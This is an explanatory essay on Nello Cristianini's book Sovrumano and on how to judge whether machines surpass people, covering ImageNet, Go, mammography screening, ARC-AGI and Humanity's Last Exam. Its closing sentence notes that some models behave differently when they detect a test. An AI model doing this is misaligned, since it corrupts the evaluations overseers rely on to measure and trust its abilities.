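# Nello Cristianini's Sovrumano and his views on superhuman artificial intelligence

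## What does Cristianini mean by a superhuman machine?

Nello Cristianini is a machine-learning researcher and professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of Bath, in England, who also writes short books on AI for general readers. In *Sovrumano* (2025), he asks whether machines can equal and surpass people, and whether people could understand what lies beyond the limits of their own intelligence. He sets aside the older question of whether machines can be intelligent. The title is Italian for "superhuman", which he uses in a less dramatic sense than most readers will expect.

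Cristianini came to the subject indirectly. He told Anthony (2024), in *Meet the Academic*, that he got his first computer, a Sinclair ZX80, in 1981, but went to a school for classics and then took a degree in physics at Trieste. His thesis, on a project he started in 1995, dealt with "probably approximately correct" learning, a mathematical theory of how many examples a machine needs before its guesses become reliable. He then took a master's degree in London and a doctorate at Bristol. Before Bath, he worked at Royal Holloway in London, the University of California, Davis, and Bristol, and he wrote books on the statistical theory of machine learning.

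*Sovrumano* is the third book in a series. The first, *La scorciatoia*, which CRC Press published in English as *The Shortcut* (2023), explains how engineers gave up on explicit rules and got intelligent behaviour from statistical patterns in data. The second, *Machina sapiens* (2024), published in English as *Machina Sapiens* (2025), is about language models, which learn by predicting missing words in text and turned out to be able to hold a conversation and pass university exams. The fourth, *Forma mentis*, follows researchers who try to read the machines' thoughts, according to Donghi's review, *Verso un'etologia dell'IA* (2026).

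The three parts of *Sovrumano* are named after three common terms. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) means a system that performs very well at one well-defined task or a few. Bonasera (2025), in *Macchine e noi*, an essay on the first three books, quotes Cristianini as saying that such agents reach very high performance but are extremely specialised. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can perform the full range of human cognitive tasks. In an interview with Feltri (2025), *Where Artificial Intelligence Has Already Surpassed Us*, Cristianini gives examples ranging from translating Latin to diagnosing illness and inventing drugs. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would exceed people in every cognitive respect and take on tasks that people cannot even attempt.

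According to its contents list, the English edition, Cristianini's *Superhuman* (2027), has four chapters on narrow AI, eight on AGI and four on superintelligence, so half the chapters concern machines that match people. The AGI chapters cover how to measure a mind and the two routes that might lead to AGI, larger models and step-by-step reasoning. CRC Press gives the edition a 2027 copyright date, but the bookseller Booktopia listed it for 3 November 2026 and took preorders. Whether it went on sale that day is unconfirmed.

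### From a hen to a superhuman machine

Cristianini starts by defining intelligence, without reference to people, as the ability to pursue a goal in new situations for which no ready-made solution exists. In *La scorciatoia*, an interview by Schiaffonati (2023) that shares its title with the book, he gives the example of a hen that has to cross a road, perhaps to escape a fox. Nobody has given the hen a procedure for doing this, so if it behaves sensibly, it has intelligence. He adds that the psychologist Jean Piaget defined intelligence more briefly as knowing what to do when you don't know what to do.

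Cristianini uses "agent" to mean any system, living or artificial, that acts in an environment to reach a goal. The hen is an agent, even though it has no language. He said he chose it to avoid the confusion that arises when people bring up consciousness, emotions and culture. *The Shortcut* does not require a brain either, and finds the same ability in plants, ant colonies and software. His favourite software example is the recommender system, the program that picks the next video on YouTube or TikTok. It has no stored answer for a new user, but after a short interaction it has learnt how to get that person's clicks, which are its goal.

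A thermostat has a goal and acts on its surroundings to reach it, and Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) count it among goal-driven systems in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*. But it does only the one thing its designer provided for, so it fails the requirement of novelty, and it would be odd to call it intelligent by the standard used for the hen.

Cristianini told Feltri that "superhuman" refers to whatever surpasses the limits of human beings, with nothing supernatural or magical about it: "a superhuman machine is simply one that has capabilities greater than mine." A crane, for example, is superhuman at lifting. A superhuman intelligence is just an agent that pursues some goal in new situations better than people can. The publisher's page for the English edition uses grander language, with a dictionary-style entry about transcending "the possibilities and limits of human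 nature".

Cristianini's definition is loose, because "greater than mine" and "beyond the limits of human beings" are different standards. Most chess programs meet the first for most readers, but only a program that beats the world champion meets the second. In the same interview, he variously compares machines with the average person, highly skilled people and top specialists. Anyone who calls a machine superhuman at something needs to specify which of these it has beaten. Read strictly, his own definition requires it to beat the top specialists.

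Under this definition, a machine can be superhuman in one ability and not in another. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend a similar picture on independent grounds in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue against linear models of intelligence and expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, a pattern they call "strange intelligence". This makes the layout of *Sovrumano* slightly awkward, since narrow, general and super look like successive levels on a single scale. A machine could gain some of the superhuman abilities in the third part while still lacking some of the ordinary ones in the second.

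### Superhuman but not universal

Cristianini told Schiaffonati in 2023 that some machines are already well above us, for instance in chess and Go, but that it is a mistake to imagine a "universal" intelligence towards which machines are moving. He said that no intelligence can work on all problems and in all environments.

He gave no argument for the impossibility there, so it is worth testing against a formal definition whose name seems to contradict him. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to measure the intelligence of any system whatever. Their informal starting point is close to Cristianini's: an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make it exact they picture a loop. The agent sends an action to its environment, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's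 goal is to collect as much reward as it can. The score is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments whose rules a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each additional bit. The sum ($\sum$) of the weighted rewards over every environment in $E$ is the agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon(\pi)$.

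Legg and Hutter weight the environments unequally because infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, and because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. An intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

An example with invented numbers shows how the sum works. It compares a specialist that plays perfect chess and does little else with a generalist that learns simple patterns but plays chess very badly. The first environment rewards the agent for alternating between two actions, the second for guessing how biased coins will land, and the third for winning at chess.

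| Environment | $K(\mu)$ | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating actions | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Biased coins | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 5 | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.069 | 0.200 |
| Plain average | | | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The generalist never wins a game of chess, but its score is nearly three times the specialist's. The real rules of chess would take far more than five bits to describe, which would widen the gap. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low universal intelligence. They rank it below a simple agent that only keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation.

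So a high score doesn't rule out total failure in a particular case. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by answering "Yes" and loses it by answering "No". By the thirteenth round any intelligent player is answering "Yes" every time, but in that round the questioner shoots whoever says "Yes". A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. "Yes" was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew.

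A general version of the trap supplies the argument that Cristianini left out. For any agent that follows a fixed program, there is an environment that contains a copy of the program, works out the agent's next action, and rewards only a different action. The agent never gets a reward there, though some other agent could do well. So, as Cristianini claimed, no such agent succeeds in every environment. But if the agent is complicated, this failure barely lowers its score, because the environment has to include the agent's program and so gets very little weight. Even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score (no computer could run it), has been proved to perform optimally only in environments where a general agent can do so at all.

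Legg and Hutter use "universal" to describe the range of environments over which they add up the score, while Cristianini uses it to mean success in all of those environments. Their measure is therefore consistent with his impossibility claim.

However, *The Shortcut* holds that there is no single general way to be intelligent and no single test for it, whereas Legg and Hutter rate everything from a random button-pusher to AIXI with a single number. The last row of the table partly supports Cristianini. With equal weights the specialist comes out ahead, so the ranking depends on which problems one chooses to count most. The no free lunch theorem gives the extreme case, in which any two optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Weighting by simplicity, though still a choice, is a reasonable way to break the tie.

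The measure also doesn't help to decide when a machine has become superhuman. Researchers can only approximate $K$, and Legg and Hutter leave the human score open. They write that a person should do well in very simple environments, but that much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and people might score no higher than some learning algorithms. Setting a human baseline means returning to particular tasks and testing people on them.

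### Machines with people inside

Cristianini's definition of an agent leaves open where an agent's boundary lies, so it can also cover a social machine, a less obvious candidate than a chess program. In the definition that Bonasera quotes from *La scorciatoia*, a social machine is any system that includes human beings, where each person performs narrow, well-defined tasks and a rigid infrastructure, nowadays usually digital, mediates and constrains their interactions. The idea is older than the web, and Cristianini and Scantamburlo give the assembly line and the bureaucracy as classic cases. In both, it hardly matters who fills each position, and the people need not know what the whole system is doing.

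They distinguish two ways of building one. A designer can break a job into instructions and pay people to follow them, as on the assembly line or on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks such as tagging photos. Or the designer can let people pursue their own ends under rules that make their combined behaviour serve another purpose. The standard example of the second is the ESP game, by the computer scientists Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish. It pairs two strangers at random, shows both the same image, and gives them points for typing the same word. They cannot communicate, so their best strategy is to type the word that best fits the picture. The players want points, but as a by-product they create a collection of accurately labelled images, which engineers need to train image-recognition software.

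According to the 2019 paper, 5,000 people can label more than 400 million images this way in a month. That is about 80,000 images per player, or roughly one every half minute, day and night, so the figure is best read as an estimate of the game's maximum output. Google licensed the game in 2006 to make its own version.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo call a social machine autonomous when it pursues its own goals and none of its participants controls it. An assembly line is not autonomous in this sense, because it needs new outside instructions to respond to a change in its surroundings. YouTube's recommender qualifies because it uses people's viewing choices to handle videos and users that did not exist when engineers built it. Those people only want something to watch and do not share the recommender's goal, which is typically clicks, sales or profit.

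In AIhub's *Interview with Nello Cristianini* (2023), Cristianini asked whether the vast social machines that emerge from billions of people online already count as superhuman intelligent agents, but he left the question open. By his definitions, it is hard to see why they wouldn't if the comparison is with one person, since no individual could match millions of videos to millions of viewers. But a large market would then qualify too, because it steers towards a price that no trader controls, and superhuman agents would have existed for centuries. A stricter test would compare the platform with the same number of people organised in some other way. Labelling images would probably fail that test, because 5,000 paid workers with a good manager could presumably do much of what 5,000 players do.

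Bonasera instead objects to Cristianini's comparison of the social machine to Adam Smith's "invisible hand", which guides a market while everyone in it pursues private ends. He sees in this the neoliberal picture of society as a spontaneous order whose purposes individuals can neither grasp nor question. He also thinks that constantly comparing human and machine abilities crowds out questions about whose purposes the algorithms embody. This is a fair criticism of Cristianini's emphasis, but it doesn't undermine his definition, because a recommender can outdo any person at finding what will hold a viewer's attention while still optimizing for a goal that a company picked. Cristianini and Scantamburlo had conceded a similar point in 2019, when they wrote that incentive schemes of this kind can move power over the system to whoever sets its reward.

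## Which abilities does he say machines already exceed?

Cristianini's main examples of superhuman machines are programs that recognise objects, play board games, read mammograms and predict the shapes of proteins. In *La superintelligenza artificiale*, a review of *Sovrumano*, Donghi (2025) sees three stages in these stories: the machine overtakes people, people refuse to believe it, and then the machine pulls away (*sorpasso, incredulità, distacco*). The first and last stages can be checked because they are claims about measured performance.

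### Recognising objects in pictures

The book's account begins in 2012 with image recognition, a task at which machines had long seemed unlikely to succeed. Donghi quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match an adult at draughts or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to make them match a one-year-old at perception.

The test was an annual contest based on ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs labelled by hand. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and the program then labelled 100,000 new pictures. It could offer five labels for each picture and was marked right if any of them matched the official label. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that the organisers allowed several guesses because a picture often shows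 several things while the official label names only one.

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, beat the runner-up by almost ten points. To find out how people compared, the researcher Andrej Karpathy practised on 500 pictures and then labelled a random sample of 1,500. He could search the list of categories and look at 13 sample pictures of each, and he labelled about one picture a minute.

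| Year | Who or what | Right label among five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | First winner | 71.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 83.6% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 93.3% |
| 2014 | Karpathy | 94.9% |
| 2015 | Microsoft's PReLU network | 95.1% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 96.4% |
| 2017 | SENet | 97.7% |

The ResNet figure comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the SENet figure comes from its designers' paper, *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017). Donghi quotes Cristianini as concluding that machines now surpass humans in visual recognition, in accuracy and in the number of categories they can learn.

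The table fits the pattern, but its human score comes from one man, Karpathy. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 pictures, scored 88.0% on a set of 258. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* (2020), five people without training scored from 74% to 89% on the task, with a median of 81%. So AlexNet was probably already ahead of the typical beginner in 2012. Karpathy's score could easily be a point too high or too low, because it is based on only 1,500 pictures. The first network to pass him was therefore effectively level with him, but ResNet's lead was too big to be explained by chance.

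*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015), which introduced that first network, cautioned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday things. The network labelled 113 of the categories perfectly but got "letter opener" wrong 49% of the time.

Karpathy's mistakes differed from GoogLeNet's. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 37% of his to confusion between similar species or breeds (ImageNet has about 120 kinds of dog) and another 24% to his not realising that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet rarely mixed up breeds, but it had trouble with small or thin objects and with photographs that had colour filters. This supports Cristianini's point about the number of categories, since much of the human disadvantage came from having to learn a thousand labels in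 a few days.

### One guess instead of five

The five guesses also helped the machines. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can list all five and be sure of a point without telling them apart. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) gave people and machines one guess instead, and accepted any label true of the picture. Three of the researchers first spent months checking which labels were true for some 40,000 images, with help from a dog-show judge on the hardest breeds. Five of the researchers then trained for the task and labelled 2,000 pictures, half from the original collection and half from a newer one other researchers had assembled by nearly the same method.

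| | Original pictures | Newer pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Five people | 91.9% to 97.3% | 91.1% to 96.7% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |

On this score, all five people beat the networks of early 2015, when machines had supposedly overtaken humans, by 3 to 9 points. Only the best networks of 2020 roughly matched the best person, and only on the original pictures. For inanimate objects, the best person got more than 99% right on both sets, while the best network got 95% and 89%. The five people were the study's own authors, and three of them had seen the test pictures at least six months earlier, so they were not a random sample. But Cristianini's strict definition requires a comparison with the best people, and these five are closer to that standard than Karpathy was after practising on 500 pictures.

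*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) explains the networks' drop on the newer pictures more favorably. More of those pictures have several valid labels, so the usual scoring can mark a correct answer wrong. This accounts for a substantial part of the drop under that scoring, but not all of it, because Shankar and colleagues accepted every valid label and the networks still lost 5 to 8 points.

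The machines' lead over humans on the original test may also have been smaller than it appeared. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected better labels for the same pictures and found that the latest networks had improved much less than their official scores suggested. Some of the apparent progress may have come from learning the habits of the people who labelled ImageNet.

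More recent results support Cristianini. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos et al., 2021) compared people and networks on 17 sets of distorted pictures and found that the best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy. However, people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and the billions of web images used to train some networks may have included similar distortions.

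Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) dealt with both problems in *LAION-C*. They invented six distortions that hardly occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, and gave 19 people two and a half seconds per picture to choose among 16 categories. Of the 58 models they tested, the best equalled or beat the best human observers, although many others did badly. So the claim that machines surpass us at naming the main object in a picture looks right today, but its date is too early, because machines overtook us closer to 2020 than to 2015.

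### Draughts, chess, Go and proteins

The oldest case in Donghi's review is Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which in 1962 beat Robert Nealey, a good player who became champion of Connecticut four years later. The program was not yet superhuman by the strict definition, because Nealey was not among the best players in the world. A clearer example is Deep Blue, which defeated Garry Kasparov, the reigning world chess champion, in 1997.

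DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. Donghi recounts that Lee apologised for being "so weak" after his third defeat. Cristianini had already told AIhub that AlphaGo was a superhuman automaton whose behaviour we cannot fully explain, and he wondered whether the same could happen in science. In the introduction to his interview, Feltri wrote that a human could not possibly win today because the algorithm has kept evolving.

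That claim turned out to be too strong. In 2022 researchers trained a second program against a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program well above human level, and it learnt to win almost every game. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect until it was too late. The second program was poor at ordinary Go. An amateur, Kellin Pelrine, then learnt the trick and beat KataGo with it, without a computer's help during play.

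This is a practical version of the trap for Legg and Hutter's agents, an environment built around one program's weakness. It doesn't make Pelrine the better Go player in any normal sense, and the machines are still far ahead of people who play normally. Machines play better Go than any person, but a person can beat them by exploiting a weakness, which matters wherever someone has a reason to look for one.

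AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. It won the 2018 round of CASP, a contest held every two years that scores predictions by how closely they match the real structure. Its co-creator Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold easily fits Cristianini's definition of superhuman, but unlike the program that beat Lee, it had no human champion to overtake. People can barely do the task unaided, and the losing teams in CASP also used software.

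### Reading mammograms

Mammograms are a harder test, because doctors already read them every day and mistakes have consequences. Donghi cites *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., *Nature*, 2020), which tested a Google system on existing scans from two countries. The British set was representative of ordinary screening. It covered almost 26,000 women at three hospital groups, according to AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* (2020). The American set was "enriched", meaning it contained a higher share of cancers than ordinary screening would.

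Compared with the radiologists' decisions, the system reduced false positives (healthy women flagged as possible cancer cases) by 5.7 percentage points in the United States and 1.2 in Britain. It reduced false negatives, or missed cancers, by 9.4 and 2.7 points.

McKinney and colleagues also compared the system with six radiologists in a separate study. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader gives a random cancer case a higher suspicion score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The system scored higher than all six radiologists and beat their average by 11.5 points. AuntMinnieEurope's *Large Google Health study gives boost to breast AI* shows one cancer that the system found and all six missed, but also one that all six found and the system missed.

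In Britain, two radiologists read each scan. In a simulation, McKinney and colleagues used the system as the second reader and found that accuracy held up while the second reader's workload fell by 88%. If the two readers share the work equally, this would reduce total reading by 44%.

Sweden's MASAI trial later measured the saving in practice at 44%. The match is partly luck, because MASAI used a different system, Transpara, in a different arrangement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Women in the comparison group had the standard two readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in the interim results for the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per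 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

The later results were clearer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, gives the rates as 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, with no significant rise in false positives. The software group also had 12% fewer cancers found between screening rounds, which are often ones that screening missed. That difference was not significant, but the trial did show that the software group was no worse off.

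These results are encouraging for AI in screening, but they compare radiologists who used the software with radiologists who didn't. The software never made decisions alone in MASAI, so the trial cannot show that it reads scans better than radiologists do.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, a Norwegian study, comes closer to that comparison. It reports what a commercial system would have flagged among scans from 2004 to 2021. If the 3% of scans it rated most suspicious were treated as positive, the system would have caught 4,871 of the 5,977 cancers found by screening and 344 of the 1,812 diagnosed between screening rounds. That is 67% of the known cancers, against 77% for the pairs of radiologists. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the software, because it doesn't count cancers the software spotted but doctors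 found only at a later screening, and a looser threshold would have caught more. Still, the results don't support the idea that the software alone beats two radiologists working together.

The gap has not clearly widened since 2020, either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compares an older and a newer version of one system on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its highest risk score to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5% against 87.1%), but to no more of those that appeared between screening rounds. Several systems from different makers reached an area under the curve of about 92% or 93% on Norwegian data, which the study describes as a possible sign of a plateau. The third stage of Donghi's pattern, in which the machine's lead grows, has not appeared here so far. Cristianini's statement to Feltri that machines read some scans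 more accurately than humans is fair if "humans" means an average radiologist working alone.

### Exams, translation and jobs

In March 2025 Cristianini told Feltri that general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 often beat the average person on mathematics and programming tests, and in certain cases even top specialists. He said they could pass university exams, make medical diagnoses and translate fluently into around 200 languages. He added that an advantage of at least 10% over the general population was well established, but he didn't name the test, so the figure can't be checked.

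Two hundred languages make 19,900 pairs, and no human translator covers more than a tiny fraction of them, so translation software is clearly superhuman in range. Showing that it also translates between two given languages better than a good professional would require testing each pair, with judges who don't know which translation came from the machine. Cristianini cited no such test in the interview.

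He said that until a few years ago a translator of less common languages could earn a good income, but that machines now handle any combination at no cost. He gave no figures for earnings or employment. Such a loss of income is plausible, but it would be weak evidence that machines exceed translators in ability, because many customers who would once have paid for a better translation will accept a free one that is good enough.

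In radiology, machines match or beat specialists at a central task but haven't taken their jobs. Cristianini told Feltri that radiologists "may be next", along with taxi drivers, journalists, teachers and doctors. Hinton had made a much bolder forecast about ten years ago, when he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. Chace (2025), who recalls the comparison in *The Road to Superintelligence*, accepts that machines can read scans better than people but points out that nobody has yet automated radiology. Radiologists also discuss scans with colleagues, compare notes about patients and decide what should happen next, all in a busy hospital.

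Chace offers no employment figures, but screening programmes are short of radiologists. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a German study, describes such a shortage and projects a growing workload as guidelines extend screening to more age groups. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026), several countries struggle to have two readers check every scan. While the shortage lasts, a workload saving like MASAI's 44% will probably help fill the gap before it puts many radiologists out of work.

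## How would we recognise a machine more intelligent than us?

Cristianini would test machines much as psychologists test people. He told Feltri that researchers already practise a kind of "machine psychometrics", giving AI systems batteries of tests and comparing each generation with the last. If people sit the same tests, researchers can see when machines catch up with them and when they pull ahead. He described these measurements as objective and repeatable.

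In Donghi's account, the part of *Sovrumano* on AGI follows evaluators, who write harder and harder tests, and trainers, who prepare machines to pass them. One chapter in Cristianini's English edition is called "The tests never end".

Psychometrics relies on the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A short exam can therefore reveal a lot about abilities it doesn't cover. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives the example of the bar exam. Someone who passes it will probably make a competent lawyer, but a model could pass and still lack abilities that every human candidate has. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, four researchers at UC San Diego who think that AGI has already arrived see a double standard, because we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.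 We do, but we need less evidence about a person because we already know a lot about people in general, so a machine needs a wider range of tests.

### Two routes and five stages

Cristianini told Feltri that developers are trying two routes to AGI. The first relies on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that making current models larger, without changing their design, will raise their general intelligence. Companies have bet billions on it. The idea came from experience with GPT. Bonasera recounts that researchers found that, with more data, GPT also got better at problems that had little to do with predicting words. The second route is reasoning, where a model works through a problem in steps before answering. Cristianini thought that both might work, possibly in combination, and that engineering would settle the matter.

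The ARC-AGI tests provide some evidence. Each puzzle in the original 2019 version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Since every puzzle has its own rule, solving them comes close to Cristianini's definition of intelligence as coping with situations that have no ready-made solution. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle.

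*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that increasing model size alone brought little progress on the foundation's tests, and that models without reasoning steps still did badly in March 2026. The breakthrough came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason before they answer. But both are large language models, and the foundation thinks such systems do best in fields where their underlying model already has good knowledge. The progress therefore looks more like the result of Cristianini's combination than of reasoning alone.

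To say how far machines had come, he used OpenAI's five stages on the way to AGI:

1. Conversationalists can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners can work through a logical argument.
3. Agents can act by themselves on the internet, for instance by finding information or paying bills in pursuit of a goal.
4. Innovators can create something new.
5. Organisations are networks of agents that work together on complex goals.

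In March 2025 he said we were in the third stage, agents. He listed the stages without a threshold for reaching each one, so this was an informed judgement rather than the kind of measurement he recommends.

### "Yes, but"

People often respond to a machine's success by naming something else that machines can't do. Cristianini calls this the "yes, but" reply and, as Donghi explains, traces it to Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. In what Turing called the argument from various disabilities, people grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insist that none will ever do X. His examples of X include being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. He said that people usually offered no support for these claims.

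Cristianini replies that researchers have since turned several items on the list into tests, including learning from experience and using words properly. Machines have also passed tests of language comprehension, general knowledge and elementary mathematics. He finds it strange that we spend billions on building a thinking machine while refusing to accept that one is possible. No test of behaviour can show whether a machine enjoys strawberries and cream, but that objection is about feelings, which his definition leaves out.

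Fear may explain some of the resistance. Turing called one response "heads in the sand", and Johnson, writing about the San Diego researchers, says some people deny that machines could match us because they worry about social upheaval. Critics who are afraid may still be right, so the objection has to be judged on its merits.

One fair "yes, but" objection is that the machine may have seen the test before. The ARC Prize Foundation found an example when it tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC test. The model received the grids as numbers, and the prompt neither mentioned ARC nor said which number stood for which colour. Yet the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code. The foundation concluded that the training data had contained plenty of ARC material. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't fully solve this. A developer can have a model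 generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones, until little in the secret test is new.

New problems are a better safeguard against memorisation. Donghi's review of *Forma mentis* describes a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad that introduced a made-up term, a "sunny" line, and asked for a proof about such lines. Systems from OpenAI and DeepMind solved it, although nobody could say how they did it. They may well have trained on thousands of older olympiad problems, but they could not have memorised this one.

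Critics can also fairly say that a test measured too little, provided they can say what was missing. The ARC series is designed to respond to such gaps. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes how each version addresses limitations that progress on the previous one revealed. The reply becomes evasive when its supporters can't name any result that would change their minds. If it requires a machine to have no weak spots, it would rule out humans too, since their abilities are also uneven, as Béchard observes in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

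### Humanity's Last Exam

The last chapter of *Sovrumano* is about a test that was supposed to settle which cognitive tasks were beyond machines. In late 2024, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI asked experts around the world to submit the hardest questions they could think of by 1 November. They hoped for at least 1,000 questions, and the finished exam has 2,500.

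Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, explain how they filtered the submissions. Each question had to have one clear answer that its writer knew but that a quick web search wouldn't find. The organisers tested the questions on leading models and rejected any that the models answered correctly. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback on the remaining questions, and organisers and experts made the final choice. The team published the 2,500 questions but kept a private set, which can show whether a model has merely memorised the public ones. ScienceBlog's *AI Scores 3% on the Hardest Test Humans Could Write* (2026) describes an Oxford classicist's question about a Roman tombstone. The question concerns an inscription in Palmyrene, a language of ancient Syria, which appears beside the Latin one.

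In early 2025 OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 8%, while GPT-4o scored 2.7%. The models were also badly overconfident. Phan and colleagues found calibration errors above 70%, which means roughly that a model might put 80% confidence on answers that were right less than 10% of the time.

The low scores are weaker evidence of the models' limits than they seem, because the organisers had removed every question the models could answer. A school class would also do badly on an exam made up only of questions it had already got wrong. Later scores are more informative, because newer models were tested on questions that earlier models had failed to answer.

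Scores rose quickly. In February 2026 Texas A&M University (2026) still presented the exam as a sign of how much knowledge "remains uniquely human". In November Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model could use tools, and the questions had been public for well over a year, so this score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. The University of Sydney article had already accused developers of cramming for the exam. Cramming and tools probably don't explain most of the 66-point rise, though scores on the private questions would be better evidence.

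No individual could get close to 74%, because someone who reads Palmyrene probably can't answer the advanced mathematics questions as well. The machine has therefore beaten each of us separately, but it can't beat all of us together on this exam, because the people who wrote the questions already knew the answers. Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score would suggest "expert-level capabilities on closed-ended academic questions", and even a perfect score couldn't show much more than that. The Center for AI Policy's *Humanity's Last Exam* argues that people could make the test harder only by getting AIs to write the questions.

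### Learning a game without the rules

The latest ARC test, ARC-AGI-3, measures how quickly a machine learns something new. It consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no rules and has to work out what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable objects so that general knowledge would help little.

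*ARC-AGI-3* tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it at the first attempt. So its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one, though a typical person might fail at several.

The score depends on the number of moves. For each level that a machine completes, it is roughly

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

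where $h$ is the number of moves that a fairly efficient human tester needed and $a$ is the number that the machine took. A machine that needs twice as many moves as the human gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. It could have got that by finishing only the easy first level of every game, in three to four times as many moves as the human. Eight months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results, which ARC Prize verified, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If Astra finished every level, 70.3% would mean it needed about 19% more moves than the human. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz gives 79% for Claude Fable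 5.2 on the standard setup.

The foundation keeps results from specially adapted setups off its official table because the extra software can contain its designers' insights. In early trials, one such program raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra's 100% covers the whole test, so it can't come from a trick that works on a single game. The standard score is still the better guide to intelligence in Cristianini's sense, because it measures how well the model performs without special preparation.

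These results undercut the foundation's view, in the same paper, that reasoning models had limited ability in new domains. But they don't make the machines superhuman by the strict definition, because the test compares them with a good performer among ten members of the public. The total is also capped at 100%, so the test can't show how far a machine is ahead of us. As with any test, the score reflects a model's ability only if the model performs as well as it can, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

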